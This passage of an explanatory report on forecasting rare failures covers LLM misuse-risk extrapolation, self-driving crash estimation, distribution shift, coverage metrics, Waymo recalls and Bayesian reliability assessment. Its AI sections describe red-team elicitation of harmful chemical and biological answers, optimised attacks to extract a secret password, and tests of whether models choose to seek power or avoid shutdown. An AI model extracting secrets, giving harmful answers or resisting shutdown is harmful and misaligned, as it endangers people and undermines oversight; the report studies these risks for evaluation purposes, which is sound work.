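The researchers fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S to 1/*n* gives the forecast for the highest score among *n* queries, −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*.

Suppose the line fitted to a test of 900 queries gives a score of −3.0 at the one-in-90 level, meaning that one query in 90 scores higher, and −2.6 at the one-in-900 level. The score rises by 0.4 for each tenfold increase in the number of queries, so the forecast for 90,000 queries is −1.8. Converted back to probabilities, these scores mean that the query at the one-in-900 level gets a harmful answer about 1.4 times in a million attempts, and the worst of 90,000 queries gets one about once in 420 attempts. If the score rose by 0.3 per tenfold increase instead of 0.4, the forecast probability for the worst query would be about a quarter as high. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the ten highest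 scores in the test, which determine the slope of the line.

### How accurate the forecasts were

To test the method, Jones and colleagues chose 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude without the usual safety training wrote 100,000 queries for each. The researchers used a small part of the queries to represent testing and a much larger part to represent use after release. They usually measured the probability that the model being tested would produce one fixed sentence containing harmful information, which they could calculate without generating any answers.

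When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. The table gives the typical error for each of three forecasts over all the test sizes, as well as the error when they fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability for any query | 47-fold | 235-fold |
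| Share of queries above a set probability | 6-fold | 4,500-fold |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 19-fold | 330-fold |

These are averages on a logarithmic scale, and a minority of very bad forecasts raise them. For the highest probability, 72% of forecasts across all sizes were within a factor of ten. Since the average error was 47-fold, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. Some of those errors matter little in practice, because it makes no difference whether a fixed sentence has a probability of 10⁻²⁰ or 10⁻³⁰.

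The probability of one sentence is also a poor measure of danger, since a model can give the same information in many ways. In a smaller experiment, the researchers therefore sampled 100 to 500 complete answers to each of 10,000 queries and checked them for a key term. Forecasts based on these samples were more accurate, typically off by a factor of about 1.5, but they covered at most 10,000 queries and excluded questions to which the model had already readily given harmful answers.

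The team also tested uses that looked harmless. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions that turned a model into an assistant for work such as sales or medicine, and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power or avoid being shut down. The estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.15 across all questions, and by a factor of about 1.5 on questions where no instructions in the test had made the model favour the bad option. A model's choice between two written options may not match what it would do as an agent.

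None of these experiments extrapolated by more than a factor of about 1,000, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion in deployment requires a factor of a million. The experiments also drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source. In deployment, people trying to misuse a model will adapt their queries to its answers, so the worst query may fall outside the distribution that the test sampled.

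### Why they are usually too high but sometimes far too low

In the experiment with dangerous substances, the straight-line forecast of the highest probability was too low only 34% of the time. Schwarzer and Niekum explain part of this tendency to err high. Fitting the line requires an estimate of how rare each of the top ten scores is. Jones and colleagues assumed that one query in 901 would exceed the highest of 900 scores. This is right on average for the share of queries above that score, but the line uses the logarithm of the share, and on that scale the highest score is on average as rare as one in about 1,600. The tenth-highest score is very close to its assumed position. The fit therefore understates the difference in rarity between the two scores, which makes scores appear to rise faster with the number of queries than they do.

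This error is in the safer direction for a developer who wants to avoid surprises, as *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* also notes. But the developer can't depend on it as a safety margin, because its size depends on the number of scores and the shape of the distribution. If the highest scores rise faster than the line, the forecast can be too low.

The largest underestimates can occur when the test contains no example of a rare kind of query. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, a model had to keep a password secret, and specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the queries. A test of 44 queries had an 87% chance of containing none, while a later set of 891 had a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the test contains no optimised attacks, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary attempts, so the line through them gives no information about the optimised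 ones.

This problem also appeared with prompts written by real people. Schwarzer and Niekum took WildChat prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen for its large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for the worst prompt among another 2,050, even though this meant extrapolating by a factor of only eight.

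The researchers propose training the model so that its highest scores follow the line more closely. In the password experiment, this reduced the forecast's average squared error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks far less likely. The training needs examples of the rare queries, and the researchers tested only kinds of query that the training had included, so it cannot be expected to correct the forecast for an attack nobody has thought of.

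### From near misses to crashes

Traffic researchers extrapolate in a similar way when they estimate crash rates from near misses. A common measure is the time between one road user leaving a point and another reaching it. Suppose a car has 100,000 encounters with pedestrians, and this gap is below 1 second in 1,000 of them, below 0.8 seconds in 100, and below 0.6 seconds in 10. Each reduction of 0.2 seconds makes the event ten times rarer. Extending this pattern three more steps gives a gap of zero, which is a collision, so the forecast is one collision in 10 million encounters. Observing even a few collisions directly would probably require tens of millions of encounters.

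*Simulating the Unseen* (2025) puts the probability of a crash in one time step of driving between one in a billion and one in a million, and shows that at such low rates even very large datasets give noisy estimates. It proposes creating altered versions of near misses to add information. This can reduce the random error, but the estimate is correct only if near misses and crashes have the same causes.

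Near misses and collisions may not have the same causes. Most near misses might occur because the car sees the pedestrian but passes a little too close, while most collisions might occur because it doesn't see the pedestrian. If the car overlooks one pedestrian in a million and hits half of those it overlooks, the collision rate is at least five in 10 million, five times the forecast. The 100,000 recorded encounters would have only about a 10% chance of including an overlooked pedestrian, so the near-miss data would probably look the same as if the car never overlooked anyone.

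The elicitation probabilities of Jones and colleagues have the advantage of measuring how often a query produces the failure itself. A gap of 0.6 seconds, by contrast, still has to be related to the probability of a collision. Both methods have difficulty with causes of failure that are absent from the recorded cases.

In Liu and colleagues' tests of Autoware, the car never hit pedestrians who used a marked crossing, and in 93% of those runs it waited several seconds after they had cleared its path. When pedestrians crossed the road elsewhere, the same software hit them in 79% of the tests. Extrapolating from the time gaps at marked crossings would have wrongly suggested that collisions with pedestrians were extremely unlikely.

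## What the test distribution leaves out

If Liu and colleagues had tested Autoware only at marked crossings, their results would have given no sign of the danger elsewhere. How much such an omission can matter depends on how often the omitted situations occur.

Let *w* be the share of real use that the tests never sampled, and let *u* be an upper bound on the failure rate in the rest. Splitting the failure rate in use into these two parts gives

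P(failure) = (1 − *w*) · P(failure | tested) + *w* · P(failure | untested) ≤ (1 − *w*)*u* + *w*,

since the tests do not rule out failure on every untested demand. Suppose people carrying something big enough to hide their outline, such as a mattress, make up 0.1% of a pedestrian detector's encounters, and no test included one. With 30,000 clean tests on other encounters, *u* is 0.01% and the bound is 0.11%. With 30 million clean tests, the bound is still just above 0.1%. More tests of the same kind cannot support a claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000.

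A few tests of the omitted part can lower the overall bound substantially. If *v* is an upper bound on the failure rate there, the overall bound becomes (1 − *w*)*u* + *wv*. To claim fewer than one failure in 10,000, the engineers could aim for *u* = 0.005% and *v* = 5%. Making both bounds hold together at 95% confidence takes about 74,000 tests without a failure on ordinary encounters and 74 on encounters with hidden outlines. Those 74 must be typical of the hidden outlines that occur in use, and someone must first notice that the original tests left them out. The engineers could also stop using the system in the untested situations, so that those situations no longer count toward *w*.

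### When the proportions are wrong

Tests often include a situation but in the wrong proportion. The *total variation distance* δ between the test distribution *Q* and the operational profile Op is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any set of situations:

δ = max |Op(*A*) − Q(*A*)| = ½ Σ |Op(*x*) − Q(*x*)|.

The situations in which the system fails are one such set *A*, so the failure rate in use is at most the failure rate on the test distribution plus δ. For a detector tested on 90% daylight images and used half the time at night, δ is 0.4 if only the proportion of day and night images changes. The detector in the earlier example had an error rate of 1.9% in the test and 5.5% in use. The bound is much higher, at 41.9%, because it allows for a system that fails on every additional night image.

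A cap on the *density ratio* often gives a tighter bound. If no situation is more than *B* times as common in use as in the tests, then

Σ I(*x*) · Op(*x*) ≤ *B* · Σ I(*x*) · Q(*x*),

so the failure rate in use is at most *B* times the test rate. Night images are five times as common in use as in the detector's tests, which gives a bound of 9.5%. These ratios are the same weights that importance sampling uses, but here the engineers need only their maximum.

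For rare failures, it matters a lot whether a bound adds to the test result or multiplies it. The table assumes that tests have shown a failure rate below one in 10,000.

| What the engineers know about use | Bound | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The tests omitted 0.1% of it and sampled the rest correctly | (1 − *w*)*u* + *w* | 11 in 10,000 |
| The total variation distance is 0.1% | *u* + δ | 11 in 10,000 |
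| No situation is more than 5 times as common as in the tests | *Bu* | 5 in 10,000 |
| The same cap holds except in 0.1% of use | *Bu* + *w* | 15 in 10,000 |

No cap on the ratio can hold if a situation that occurs in use had zero probability in the tests, so *w* has to be added again in the last row.

It is hard to show that δ is small. One way to try is to train a separate classifier to distinguish test inputs from inputs in use. Given equal numbers of both, the best possible classifier has an accuracy of (1 + δ)/2. If a trained classifier reaches 60% on a large fresh sample, δ is at least about 0.2. If it does no better than guessing, a better classifier might still tell the inputs apart. When δ is 0.001, even the best classifier is right only 50.05% of the time, and reliably distinguishing that from 50% would take about 6 million inputs. Any estimate of δ also goes out of date when use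 changes, for example when a new tool leads people to ask a chatbot for new things.

### What coverage measures predict

Engineers seldom have a figure for *w*, so they often divide the relevant situations into categories and report *coverage*, the share of those categories they have tested. The categories can be the road types, speeds, weather and lighting in the operational design domain, or events from a *scenario catalogue*, such as a car cutting in or a child running out from behind a van. Either way, coverage depends on who chose the categories, and 100% coverage may mean only that each one was tested once. A single pass rules out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above 95%.

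Conditions can vary widely within one item on a test list. In Fremont and colleagues' simulations of the hesitating-pedestrian test, only 2% of versions were unsafe, so a single run chosen at random would have had a 98% chance of recording a pass. In the tests of Autoware, a single item for pedestrians crossing the road would have combined marked crossings with the far more dangerous crossings elsewhere. There is little evidence that completing more of a list leads to fewer failures on the road, partly because companies rarely publish their lists together with their failures.

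*Combinatorial coverage* addresses failures that occur only when several conditions hold at once. Ten factors with five values each give 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations, but only 1,125 pairs of values (45 pairs of factors, each with 25 pairs of values). Each test covers 45 of these pairs, so a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover them all. Those tests may still miss a failure that requires three particular values, because any given test has only about a 1 in 125 chance of including all three, and forty tests have roughly a 27% chance.

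There is good evidence that testing every pair of factors finds most faults in conventional software. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) examined failure reports in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*. One or two factors were enough to trigger 97% of the failures in medical devices, 93% in a NASA database, 76% in a web browser and 70% in a web server, and no failure needed more than six. It is less clear that this applies to camera images, whose content does not divide naturally into ten factors. Testing every pair also does not measure a failure rate, because it gives a common pair the same weight as one that occurs once a decade. Even if 40 such tests were a random sample of use, passing all of them would give a 95% upper confidence bound of about 7% on the failure rate.

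Engineers can also measure how much of a network their tests activate. *Neuron coverage* is the share of a network's units whose output exceeds a set threshold in at least one test, much like the share of a program's statements that a test suite has run. Pei and colleagues introduced it in 2017 with a testing tool called DeepXplore. The evidence that it helps predict failures is poor. In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), Li, Ma and colleagues found no strong correlation between the coverage of a set of natural inputs and the number of those inputs that the network misclassified. They suspected that earlier, more favourable results came from searching for *adversarial examples*, inputs altered slightly to cause an error, and had little to do with coverage.

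In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) deliberately generated tests that raised neuron coverage, and found that these tests revealed fewer defects and looked less natural. Some later coverage criteria take account of which inputs are likely to occur, but Dong and colleagues point out that the existing ones all aim to find as many adversarial examples as possible, which is a different task from assessing reliability.

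### Weighting small regions by their use

Dong and colleagues' own method keeps the idea of dividing up the inputs but adds the two quantities that coverage lacks, which are how often each region occurs and how often the system fails there. They divide the input space into *cells*, estimate the share of use Opᵢ that falls in each cell, estimate the share λᵢ of inputs in the cell that the system gets wrong, and add up the products:

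P(failure) = Σ Opᵢ · λᵢ.

Each cell has to be small enough that all its inputs have the same correct answer. Engineers can then generate thousands of slightly altered versions of one labelled image and count the wrong answers without asking a person to label each version. Research on robustness uses the same kind of evidence to check whether any nearby input causes an error, while this method estimates the proportion that do. Dong and colleagues argue that the proportion is more useful in practice, since every real application accepts some risk and perfect robustness is rarely achievable. They also compare each output with the correct answer, so a wrong answer counts as an error even if the classifier gives it for every version.

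The calculation is easy to follow with four large cells, although real ones would be far smaller.

| Pedestrian | Share of use | Failure rate in the cell | Failures per million encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near, daylight | 60% | 1 in 100,000 | 6 |
| Far, daylight | 30% | 1 in 10,000 | 30 |
| Near, night | 8% | 5 in 10,000 | 40 |
| Far, night | 2% | 1 in 100 | 200 |

The total is 276 failures per million encounters, and nearly three-quarters of them come from the rarest cell. If distant pedestrians at night made up 4% of encounters and those in daylight 28%, the total would be 474. Correcting an error of two percentage points in the operational profile would thus raise the estimate by more than 70%, with no change to the detector. Any margin of error has to include the uncertainty in both Opᵢ and λᵢ.

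The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of input values. A grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, a common size for test sets of handwritten digits, has 784 values. Splitting each value into two ranges gives 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, cells. Almost all of them contain meaningless noise, and no dataset could include examples from more than a tiny fraction of the others. If engineers test only the cells around their recorded images, the share of use that falls outside those cells, *w*, is untested, and the bound at the start of this section applies again.

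Estimating the operational profile also becomes harder as inputs gain more features. A common method, kernel density estimation, places a smooth hump on each recorded input and adds the humps together. Under standard conditions, halving its typical error takes eight times as much data for inputs with two features and about 4,000 times as much for inputs with 20. Engineers can use another neural network to compress each image into a few numbers before dividing up the space. They then have to show that images with similar compressed values also have similar failure rates, which is hard to check for failures they have never seen. Dong and colleagues tried their method on benchmark datasets, a simulated underwater vehicle and a physical ground vehicle. They think these obstacles are inherent in assessing learned systems and that their method brought them to light.

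### The share of situations nobody has seen

Records from use can give an estimate of *w* even though the missing situations are, by definition, not in them. The mathematician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the basic idea to Alan Turing. If observers sort *N* independent observations into classes and *N*₁ of the classes appear exactly once, the *Good–Turing estimate* of the probability that the next observation belongs to an unseen class is

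*N*₁/*N*.

The estimate treats the next observation as if it were one of the existing *N*, set aside at random. The chance that the set-aside observation's class is absent from the remaining *N* − 1 is exactly *N*₁/*N*, because *N*₁ of the observations are the only ones in their class.

Suppose a fleet records 10,000 independent encounters with roadworks, and engineers sort them by layout, lighting and type of barrier. Twenty classes appear once and ten appear twice. The estimated chance that the next encounter belongs to a new class is 20/10,000 = 0.2%. With *N*₂ for the number of classes that appear twice, an approximate standard error is

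√[*N*₁(1 − *N*₁/*N*) + 2*N*₂] / *N* = √39.96 / 10,000 = 0.063%,

so a rough 95% interval is 0.08% to 0.32%. If the engineers had tested every class in the record but none outside it, they could use 0.32% as a cautious value of *w*. A new class does not necessarily cause a failure, but without further evidence they cannot exclude one.

The result depends on how finely the engineers divide the classes.

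| How they sort the same 10,000 encounters | Classes seen once | Estimated unseen share |
|---|---|---|
| All roadworks together | 0 | 0% |
| By layout, lighting and type of barrier | 20 | 0.2% |
| By the exact position of every cone | 10,000 | 100% |

The calculation in each row is correct, but a division into classes is useful for bounding failures only if a system that handles one member of a class will also handle the others. Engineers can't confirm this from the record alone, and a learned system may respond differently to two scenes that look the same to a person.

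Repeated observations of one event also distort the estimate. If 50 cars pass the same unusual closure in one night, its class appears 50 times and no longer counts towards *N*₁. Treating those passes as independent would make the estimated chance of meeting an unseen class too low, so the engineers should count closures instead of passes.

### Why fixing each surprise may not help

Developers often test a self-driving car by driving it until something goes wrong, fixing the cause and driving on. Whether this makes the car safe depends on how the risk is spread among different kinds of surprise. In *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018), Philip Koopman, a vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that many surprises, each of them rare, can together account for most of the risk.

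The table compares two worlds in which a car averages one dangerous surprise per million miles. In both, the car drives 300 million miles, and engineers permanently fix every kind of surprise they see.

| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between surprises of one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Expected number of surprises seen | 300 | 300 |
| Expected number of kinds never seen | 5 | 99,700 |
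| Miles between surprises after the repairs | 20 million | 1.003 million |
| Good–Turing estimate of the unseen share | 5% | 99.7% |

The repairs remove 95% of the risk in the first world, while about 300 successful repairs remove 0.3% of it in the second. A car's makers can tell the two worlds apart by counting the kinds of surprise seen only once, but not by counting all the surprises. Koopman concluded that, because the makers may never finish listing the surprises, a car also needs to recognise unfamiliar situations and stay safe until it has dealt with them.

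Waymo's recent recalls cover a variety of uncommon situations. In December 2025, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), from the federal road-safety regulator NHTSA, described cars that stopped for a school bus but set off again while its lights were still flashing. Five months later, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) described cars on faster roads that slowed for a flooded lane but did not stop. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that another recall, in November 2026, followed a collision in which a car had obeyed a police officer's directions before something briefly blocked its view of the officer. These cases fit Koopman's argument, but a handful of recalls cannot show how many other kinds of uncommon situation remain.

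### Closed freeway lanes

The June 2026 recall is the best documented of these cases, and it involved a hazard Waymo had reportedly considered beforehand. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles in November 2025 (*Taking riders further, safely with freeways*, 2025). Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025) reports that the cars used the same software and sensors as on city streets, and that Waymo added closed-course and simulation testing for freeway conditions. eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides* mentions "millions of miles" of freeway driving with employees and guests. San Antonio Observer's *Waymo Launches Freeway Robotaxi Rides For First Time* lists construction among the hazards Waymo said it had studied.

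In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says that in the spring six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones, and seven in the Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo attributed the Bay Area entries to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. The new software was meant to recognise these zones better, give them more priority and slow the car when it might be in one.

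The entries resumed in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) takes the later figures from the second recall, which covered 4,488 vehicles.

| Dates in 2026 | Recorded entries | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6 | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved awareness of closures |
| 18 May | 7 | Restricted freeway driving again, then recalled and updated the software |
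| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Updated the software on 6 November |
| 9 November | 3 | Withdrew from freeways and issued a second recall |

Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates the last three entries to 5 November, which would put them before the update, but the recall notice quoted in Wilkins (2026), *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, puts them a few days after it. The California regulator barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and its spokesman told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*) that the latest incidents had come after "prior restrictions and corrective actions". Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn entries. Its published crash comparison would not have revealed the problem, because it counts only crashes and leaves out freeways.

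None of this shows that Waymo's tests omitted closed lanes. The June recall report describes the failures and the repair, but not the testing before launch. The tests may have lacked closures of these kinds, or the cars may have passed simulated versions and failed real ones. The tests may also have sampled closures fairly but included too few. For example, a clean record over 3 million freeway miles would give an upper bound of one entry into a closed lane per million miles, and at that rate a fleet would have 13 entries in 13 million miles. Millions of test miles without an entry would therefore be consistent with the later failures.

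Miles are also a poor unit for measuring this failure, because a car can drive thousands of them without encountering a closed lane. Closures encountered are a better unit. The 13 entries in the spring are closer to three independent events than to 13. They happened on only three dates, five on one and seven on another, probably because many cars with the same software encountered the same or similar closures.

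Whether the autumn entries count as a new surprise depends on how one defines the classes. If "closed freeway lane" is one class, Waymo had seen it by April and by 9 November had tried at least three times to fix it. Koopman's table, in which every repair works, would then be too optimistic. If differences in cone layout, traffic and other hazards make separate classes, each repair may have worked for the closures that prompted it but not for others. The recall reports do not give enough detail to decide between these explanations. The school-bus problem has a similar history. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations under federal investigation happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy.

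For now, driverless cars are being kept off freeways, which avoids the closures but doesn't make the software better at handling them. According to Potter, California wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones before it lets them return, and Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. To show with 95% confidence that a car would enter fewer than one in 1,000 closures, the cars would have to encounter about 3,000 representative closures without entering any. A closure where the specialist took over could not simply count as a success.

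## Adding other evidence and carrying a record over to new versions

The figure of 3,000 closures is based only on the test results. Engineers usually also know about the system from reviewing its design, running it in simulation and driving earlier versions. *Bayesian inference*, which Littlewood and Strigini used to predict further running without failure, can combine this knowledge with the test results. The engineers start with a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates. They multiply the probability of each rate by the chance that a system with that rate would have produced the observed record, then rescale the products to add up to one. The resulting distribution gives the probability that the failure rate is below the target.

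A prior has to cover every possible failure rate, and engineers can seldom defend that much detail. Suppose they can justify an even chance that the pedestrian detector fails at most once in 100,000 encounters, but have no idea how bad it is otherwise. They might complete the prior with a Beta distribution, which is easy to update. In one simple version, the probability that the failure rate exceeds *p* halves each time *p* rises by 0.00001, so the chance that it exceeds one in 10,000 is (½)¹⁰, or about 0.1%. The engineers then appear to be 99.9% confident, before any testing, that the detector fails less than once in 10,000 encounters, but that confidence comes from the shape of the curve rather than from anything they know about the detector.

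A long record with many failures would correct such a mistake. But Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) warn in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that when a record has few or no failures, the conclusion is very sensitive to the prior. Such records are normal for safety-critical systems.

### The worst prior that fits the stated beliefs

In *conservative Bayesian inference*, engineers state only the beliefs they can defend. Many priors fit those beliefs, and the engineers use the one that gives the lowest confidence that the target is met. Salako and Zhao, in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), say that Bishop and colleagues introduced the idea in 2011.

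Suppose the engineers believe with probability θ that the failure rate is at most ε. Their target *p* is higher than ε, and *n* independent tests produce no failures. The worst prior then puts all its probability on two failure rates. If the system is as good as the engineers hope, its rate is exactly ε, because among good systems this one is the least likely to produce a clean record. If it is not, its rate is just above *p*, because among systems that miss the target this one is the most likely to pass. The worst-case confidence that the system meets the target is

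θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ].

Take a target of 10⁻⁴ and 10,000 failure-free demands. If the engineers' belief is that the system has no faults at all, ε is zero. A system just above the target would get through 10,000 demands with probability 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 0.368. With 90% prior confidence that there are no faults, the result is

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.368) = 96%,

and with 50% it is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.368) = 73%.

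| Prior confidence in no faults | Worst-case confidence after 10,000 clean demands | Clean demands needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 96% | 7,500 |
| 50% | 73% | 29,400 |
| 10% | 23% | 51,400 |

The classical calculation requires about 30,000 demands without a failure, whatever the engineers believed beforehand. When their prior confidence is counted, strong confidence cuts this number to a quarter, 50% confidence leaves it almost unchanged, and weak confidence increases it. Even in the most favourable row, the tests raised confidence by only six percentage points.

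If the prior belief that the detector fails at most once in 100,000 encounters is 50%, then 10,000 encounters without a failure give a worst-case confidence of 71% that it meets the 10⁻⁴ target. The Beta curve chosen for convenience gives more than 99.9%. Salako and Zhao compare the two approaches using a prior belief of 75% and a different Beta curve. Their settings imply a confidence of 88% in the worst case and about 99% with the curve.

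Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, point out that under this method, if the engineers have stated no belief about failure rates below ε, no number of failure-free tests will support a claim that the rate is below ε.

They also warn against reusing a worst-case prior for a different question. Suppose the engineers are 90% sure that there are no faults and see 1,000 demands without a failure. Under the prior that gives the lowest confidence in the 10⁻⁴ target, the chance of failure on the next demand is 9 in a million. A prior that puts the remaining 10% on a failure rate of one in 1,000 fits the same belief, but under it the chance is 39 in a million. Engineers who want a cautious forecast of the next demand therefore have to find the worst prior for that forecast.

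### Where the prior confidence could come from

A nuclear reactor's protection system may be simple enough to contain no faults. Salako and Zhao do not expect the same of driving software, because it relies on imperfect machine learning for a complex task. So the starting belief about a learned system has to be that it fails very rarely, rather than that it never fails.

Zhao and colleagues suggested in 2019 that such a belief could rest on a separate safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car when the main software behaves dangerously. This subsystem can be simple and avoid machine learning, so engineers can verify it by established methods. But its chance of success depends on the situations that the learned software creates. If it gets its list of pedestrians from the main detector, it will not stop the car for someone the detector has missed, however thoroughly engineers have verified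 the subsystem's code.

The 2020 paper proposes starting with similar systems that passed similar checks and finding what share of them proved free of safety faults after long use. Showing with 95% confidence that this share is at least 90% takes 29 comparable systems, all free of such faults, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. Each must have run long enough for any faults to appear. Far fewer than 29 such histories exist for driverless cars, and the designs change so quickly that it is hard to say which ones count as similar.

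*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) lists other evidence, including independent test results, robustness analyses and records of how carefully the developers worked. Experts can turn this evidence into a probability through formal interview procedures, which make their reasoning easier to check and reduce some biases. These procedures do not produce a single correct number, so Salako and Muhammad recommend repeating the calculation with other defensible values. In the example above, lowering the prior confidence from 90% to 80% lowers the result from 96% to 92%.

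The engineers must also avoid counting the same evidence twice. If a million simulated encounters helped persuade them that the detector was good, those encounters are already in the prior and cannot also count as clean tests.

### What prior belief is worth in miles

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to Kalra and Paddock's question of how far driverless cars must go without a death to show that they are no worse than human drivers. With 90% prior confidence that the cars are 100 times safer, 69 million miles without a death are enough for 95% confidence that they are no worse, compared with 275 million in the classical calculation. With only 10% prior confidence, the requirement rises to 476 million. Zhao and colleagues use the 90% as an illustration and do not argue that it is justified for any actual car.

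By Zhao and colleagues' formula, one death raises the required mileage from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The probability of the record now includes a factor of *x*, the rate of deaths per mile, so a death counts most heavily against the safest cars. The engineers therefore need to state how safe a car could possibly be. Zhao and colleagues chose a minimum of one death in 10¹⁵ miles, since tyres and engines can fail even if the software is perfect. In the worst case, a good car has exactly this rate, so a death that would be fairly ordinary for a bad car is extremely unlikely for a good one.

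This result depends heavily on the assumed minimum death rate, although that minimum has almost no effect when there are no deaths. If the minimum were one death in 10¹² miles, the requirement would be about 920 million miles. Such a low rate is also nearly impossible to check. The methods can give very different requirements. In the study's example with 43 deaths, supporting a claim of about 20% fewer deaths than human drivers takes 6.4 billion miles with a flat prior and 79 billion with the worst-case one.

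### When a longer clean record lowers confidence

All these results treat the tests as independent. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) allow for engineers being unsure of this. In their model, the chance of failure on one demand depends on whether the system failed on the previous one. In the extreme case, a system that succeeds on its first demand will succeed on all the others in the test. A system with a failure rate of one in 10,000 would then have a 99.99% chance of passing, whether the test had ten demands or ten million. Something similar can happen in practice if every test is too easy, or if the program that checks the answers misses failures.

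The table assumes a target of 10⁻⁴ and 90% prior confidence that the failure rate is at most 10⁻⁵. In the last column, the engineers also allow for a 1% chance that results are positively correlated, meaning that successes tend to follow successes.

| Clean demands | Worst-case confidence, tests certainly independent | With a 1% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 96% | 95% |
| 50,000 | 99.9% | 98% |
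| 500,000 | nearly 100% | 38% |
| 1,000,000 | nearly 100% | 0.4% |

A system that fails once in 100,000 demands should fail about ten times in a million, and has only a one in 22,000 chance of not failing at all. After a million demands without a failure, a problem with the tests is a far more plausible explanation, even though the engineers thought it unlikely at the start. In Salako and Zhao's examples, confidence likewise rises, peaks and then falls towards zero. The opposite doubt, that failures and successes tend to alternate, makes no visible difference.

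The collapse occurs partly because the engineers have said so little about the system. What they have stated is consistent with every good system having a failure rate of exactly 10⁻⁵, whereas a much better system would easily produce the clean record. If they can justify 90% confidence that there are no faults at all, a 1% doubt about independence limits their eventual confidence to 98.9%, and a 5% doubt limits it to 94.7%. More tests of the same kind cannot raise these limits. To do that, the engineers would have to check the tests, for example by planting known faults to see whether the tests reveal them.

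In some of Salako and Zhao's scenarios, a long record with a few failures gives more confidence than an equally long record with none. This is because an isolated failure shows that the tests can produce a failure and that the system can recover afterwards, which rules out the extreme form of correlation.

### Records that omit the type of failure

Salako and Muhammad studied the effect of missing detail in the record. They considered a safety monitor in a driverless car, which can fail by intervening when there is no danger or by allowing a dangerous planned manoeuvre. Some logs record only that the monitor failed.

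As long as there are no failures, the worst-case confidence is the same whether or not the log records failure types. After one failure, it can differ greatly. Suppose the engineers have stated 90% confidence that the monitor's total failure rate is very low, but nothing about how that rate divides between needless interventions and dangerous manoeuvres it allows. Their belief then allows for the possibility that a good monitor sometimes intervenes needlessly but never allows a dangerous manoeuvre. If the log shows that the monitor did allow one, it cannot be good in that sense, and the worst-case confidence drops to zero permanently. If the log shows only "one failure", they would calculate that more operation without failures could restore their confidence.

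Evidence that even a good monitor occasionally makes each type of error prevents the drop to zero, but ignoring the type of failure still makes a large difference. In one example, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions before its first failure. Restoring 95% confidence then takes about 10 billion more correct decisions if the engineers ignore the type of failure, and about 10 trillion if they include it. The example uses invented records and no real monitor will be tested at this scale, so the figures mainly show that a calculation meant to be cautious can be far too optimistic.

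When the failure types are unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible way of dividing the failures among the types and using the lowest value. Recording the types is better, but someone has to work out whether each intervention was necessary, as with a safety driver's takeover.

### Software updates and new cities

A test record describes a particular version in particular conditions. When the software, the place or the use changes, engineers could discard the old record and start again. This requires no assumption about how the versions compare, but the new version must stay unchanged while it builds its own record. Waymo's fleet drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. At that pace, it would take about 16 months to collect the 275 million miles that the classical calculation requires, and about four months to collect the 69 million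 that are enough with strong prior confidence. Waymo began replacing the release behind its school-bus recall after 11 weeks.

Waymo's published safety figures pool all its software releases. Using such a total as evidence about the current version requires assuming that every version has the same failure rate. Suppose earlier versions had one failure per million miles over 250 million miles, and a new version has ten per million over its first 10 million. The pooled rate is (250 + 100)/260, or about 1.35 per million, which looks like a small increase even though the new version fails ten times as often as the earlier ones.

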